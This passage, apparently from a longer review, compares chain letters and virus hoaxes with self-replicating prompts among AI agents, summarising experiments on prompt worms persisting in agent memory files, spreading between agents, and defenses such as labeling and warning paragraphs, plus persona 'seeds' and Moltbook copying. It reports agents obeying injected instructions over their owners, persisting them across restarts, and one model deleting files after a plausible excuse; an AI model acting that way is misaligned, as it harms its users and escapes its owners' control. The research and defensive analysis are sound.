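This is a direct test of a retention feature, because the researchers removed only one part of the text. Nobody ran such a test on "You touched this letter so you have to keep it!" or any other phrase in a paper chain letter. The result applies only to agents with this kind of memory, and the researchers made infection easier by letting the prompt override the agents' original instructions.

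Lee and Tiwari also tested defenses. Labeling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the success rate by only 5 percent. Marking text from other agents with a special symbol stopped every attack except a prompt designed to get around it, which succeeded 76 percent of the time. Combining the two methods stopped all the attacks they tried, but they wrote those attacks by hand and warn that prompts generated by a program might do better.

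### Agents that keep files

In 2026 researchers began testing OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs agents and had more than 40,000 active copies. At the start of every session, an OpenClaw agent reads files that describe its personality and duties, so an instruction that gets into these files can last much longer than one in a single conversation.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, ran 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instruction, carried it out after a restart and then passed it on. The success rate was 63 percent overall and ranged from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with MiniMax-M2.5. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, the instruction was still in every agent's files after five restarts.

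Unlike a luck letter, an infected agent could also answer questions and try again. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent within three attempts. The longest chains reached five agents, the most the researchers tested. Chains were shorter when each model had to write out the instructions again, because orders gradually turned into suggestions.

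To estimate R, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent would contact five others in each round:

- MiniMax-M2.5: 5 × 0.84 = 4.2
- Kimi-K2.5: 5 × 0.40 = 2.0

The success rates come from the experiment, but the figure of five contacts is a guess. If an infected agent met only one new agent before its owner cleaned it up, R would be below 1 even with MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers found that isolating the agent from the rest of the computer stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls turned on.

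Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL called similar instructions "mind viruses". According to the Russian security magazine Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), some gave the agent a belief, such as the superiority of AI, while others told it to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency. About 88 percent of attempts to pass on an instruction went through the file that describes an agent's personality, and 55 percent of these infected the next agent. The other 12 percent went through ordinary files, with a success rate of about 17 percent. Overall, this makes

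0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

so an infected agent would have to try about two others for R to reach 1.

The researchers also passed instructions along chains of 20 agents. All four practical instructions survived to the end, and some had changed in ways that made them better at infecting new agents. The chains showed variation and inheritance, two of the conditions for evolution, but a single chain has no competing variants for selection to act on. The instructions may have improved because of the way models tend to rewrite such texts, or by chance, since only some of them improved.

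The best defense was one paragraph that warned agents about mind viruses. It almost completely stopped the spread among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested more than 150 variants over 15 rounds of trying to get around it, but none infected more than one agent in a chain. A developer can show every agent this warning at the start of every session, whereas advisories about virus hoaxes had to reach people who might not read them.

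### Whether any have spread outside a laboratory

No public report seems to describe a self-replicating prompt spreading through strangers' agents. In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still described Morris II as evidence that such a worm was feasible, not as one seen on public email. Other examples are also demonstrations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 prompt-based attacks and classifies three as worms, including AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through shared code. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes tests in controlled environments.

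Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that Microsoft's Copilot could read but people couldn't see. When someone used the document as a source for a new one, Copilot copied the instructions into the new file. People would then spread the instructions by sharing the file, much as they spread messages on banknotes by spending them. Microsoft confirmed the behavior, but two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days and withheld the text of the prompt.

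OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026, that its internal testing system, GPT-Red, had found self-replicating prompts in simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the prompts into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools. The company said it would train future models not to reproduce such prompts.

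According to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a programmers' wiki and used it as a public message board. This shows that agents can find and use a shared channel, but not that any message caused its readers to copy it.

The lack of known outbreaks is only weak evidence that none has happened. An infected assistant might add a few odd sentences to an email without its owner noticing, and a company that stops an outbreak may not announce it.

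A program can also use a model to spread without being a self-propagating text. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses a model to work out how to break into each new computer on a closed test network, so it can spread without a reader accepting a request.

### Persona texts that people post

Another kind of text has spread in public, and people have done much of the copying. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who believed they had "awakened" a personality in ChatGPT. These personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Users posted the personas' messages on Reddit, and some also posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in other people's chats. They also made "spores", longer records that allow a particular persona to continue in a new chat or a different model.

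Most spores were for personal use, like the Letters from Heaven. People wrote seeds for others to use, which makes them more like luck letters.

A seed needs two kinds of host, a person and a model. The person has to find it interesting enough to paste into a chat, and the model then has to adopt the persona. The seed spreads further only if the person also posts it or a new one. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots."

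Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, and collected her cases by hand. She found almost no cases from before January 2025, a few over the next months and a sudden increase in early April. She also tried a few seeds with ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the right kind of persona. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), which disputes two of her claims, says nobody else had studied these public posts in such depth.

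Her test of the seeds is the best evidence that the texts can reproduce the behavior, but it was small. She judged the results herself and doesn't report trying other mystical prompts for comparison. If those had worked as often, the wording of a seed would matter little.

We also don't know how many people a posted seed reaches. CivAI says users started projects, which might include spreading seeds, in about 30 percent of cases. Suppose that all of these users posted seeds and that half of the people who tried one got a persona. Each poster would then need about seven people to try a seed, because

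7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 1

The real number would have to be higher, since many projects were websites, manifestos or campaigns for AI rights.

### Who is missing from the evidence

Lopez looked for people who posted about their personas, so her cases can't show how many others had similar conversations and told nobody. The surviving copies of the Iraq petition had the same problem. Lopez lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but doesn't compare these users with similar users who never developed a persona.

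She also says that GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases. She estimates in the same post that GPT-4o handled about 65 percent of ChatGPT queries, so most cases would involve it even if every model were equally likely to produce these personas. A count of cases for each model would show whether GPT-4o's share was larger than 65 percent.

A more basic problem is that similar posts don't have to be copied from each other. One model talking to millions of people may give many of them the same spirals and symbols. Lopez reports that some users were upset to find "their" ideas in other people's posts and thought someone had stolen them. She takes this as evidence that the themes arose independently. Sperber's objection applies here too, with the language model as the source of the attraction.

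The timing also suggests that the model started many of the cases. The increase came shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on March 27, and interest cooled in August, when OpenAI temporarily retired the model. If seeds had been the main cause, cases should have increased more gradually as people found and reposted the seeds. Both could have contributed, with the model starting most of the cases and seeds adding others.

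Researchers could separate them by following new users who had never seen a seed, counting how many developed such a persona anyway, and comparing those users with people who had tried a seed. Chat records would also show whether the seed came before the first mention of spirals, which a Reddit account usually can't.

### Parasites or believers

One reader replied to Lopez that the comparison with parasites leaves out the users' reasons. If someone believes a persona is a conscious being in trouble, posting its messages is an attempt to help. The reader compared her approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people while ignoring what Christians believe.

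Another reader answered that researchers can study the copying without deciding whether the personas are conscious. That is true, but the first reader pointed out that predicting which texts will spread still requires knowing why people pass them on.

Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought the personas also inflated their sense of their own importance. In her view, good intentions don't make the relationship less parasitic if it harms the user. She tried to write that most cases were harmless but found she couldn't honestly say so. To protect individual users, she left out details of their beliefs, which makes her judgment of harm hard to check.

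*Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction might be that personas whose users post seeds become more common than personas that only keep one user talking. Testing this would require following both kinds over time, including those that never appear on Reddit.

### Copied posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) explains that its interface limits direct posting by people, while agents post through an API. The forum seems ideal for watching texts spread between models. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51.2 percent of comments were exact duplicates and that about a fifth of posts weren't original. One comment appeared 10,637 times.

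These numbers don't show that the texts caused their own copying. One account can post the same comment thousands of times without persuading any other agent to repeat it. It would be better to know how many different agents posted a text after reading it and whether the text had asked them to, but the duplicate counts don't include this information.

Agents can also sound alike without copying each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers 6,159 agents during the forum's first three and a half days. About 68 percent of their distinct messages contained language about identity, and 9.4 percent used phrases such as "my human". Many agents probably ran on the same few models with similar instructions, so they could have produced these phrases independently.

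People may have been responsible for much of the rest. An agent's owner can tell it what to post, and the security company Wiz called Moltbook a network that "any human can control" in the title of a report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behavior. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), that study attributes the forum's talk of consciousness, religion and hostility towards people to human direction. *When Agents Talk* also cites research suggesting that agents teach each other, so the extent of human influence isn't settled.

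Researchers could trace copies on Moltbook, as Adamic and colleagues did on Facebook, by checking which posts an agent had read before it repeated a text. They would also need the owner's instructions, because an agent might write the same slogan whether its owner told it to or another agent's post persuaded it.

### Why each host complies

The table compares the new texts with two older ones at each of the four steps.

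| Text | Retention | Compliance | Copying | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck letter | Fear of throwing it away | Promise and threat | A person | A person, by post |
| Virus hoax | Urgency | Duty to friends | An email program | A person, by email |
| Prompt in an email assistant | Automatic storage | The model reads it as an instruction | The model | An automatic reply |
| Prompt in a Word document | A person saves the file | The model reads it as an instruction | The model | A person shares the file |
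| Seed | A person saves or posts it | Curiosity, duty and identity | A person, by pasting | A person, in a public post |

The prompt in the infected email doesn't need a promise or a threat if the assistant's model treats it as an instruction. It doesn't need a copy quota either, because the assistant can add it to one reply after another for as long as that email stays in the mailbox. A reader of a luck letter usually makes only one round of copies.

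Seeds appeal to people's sense of duty and identity. A user who believes that a persona is conscious may feel obliged to help it find others, and personas often give their users titles such as "Flamebearer". Seeds also give the model an identity by describing the character it should adopt. Some of the mind viruses did the same by entering the file that describes an agent's personality. They succeeded more often there than in ordinary files, but this isn't clear evidence that identity persuades models, because agents read the personality file automatically and may never open the others.

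Some prompts for agents also use older forms of persuasion. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, infected agents appealed to authority when another agent hesitated, as earlier hoaxes had done by citing the FCC. In the mind virus study, Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted files after a message gave it the believable reason that a previous user had left a mess on a shared computer. If developers teach models to ignore plain instructions in emails, the prompts that still work may be those that give a believable reason.

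Lee and Tiwari's prompt included a promise of a reward if the model obeyed and a threat of a penalty if it continued with its original task. They didn't test whether either made a difference. Researchers could find out by running the prompt with and without the promise and threat on a closed network. They could repeat the test thousands of times, because a model, unlike a person who has already read a luck letter, can start each trial with no memory of the last one.
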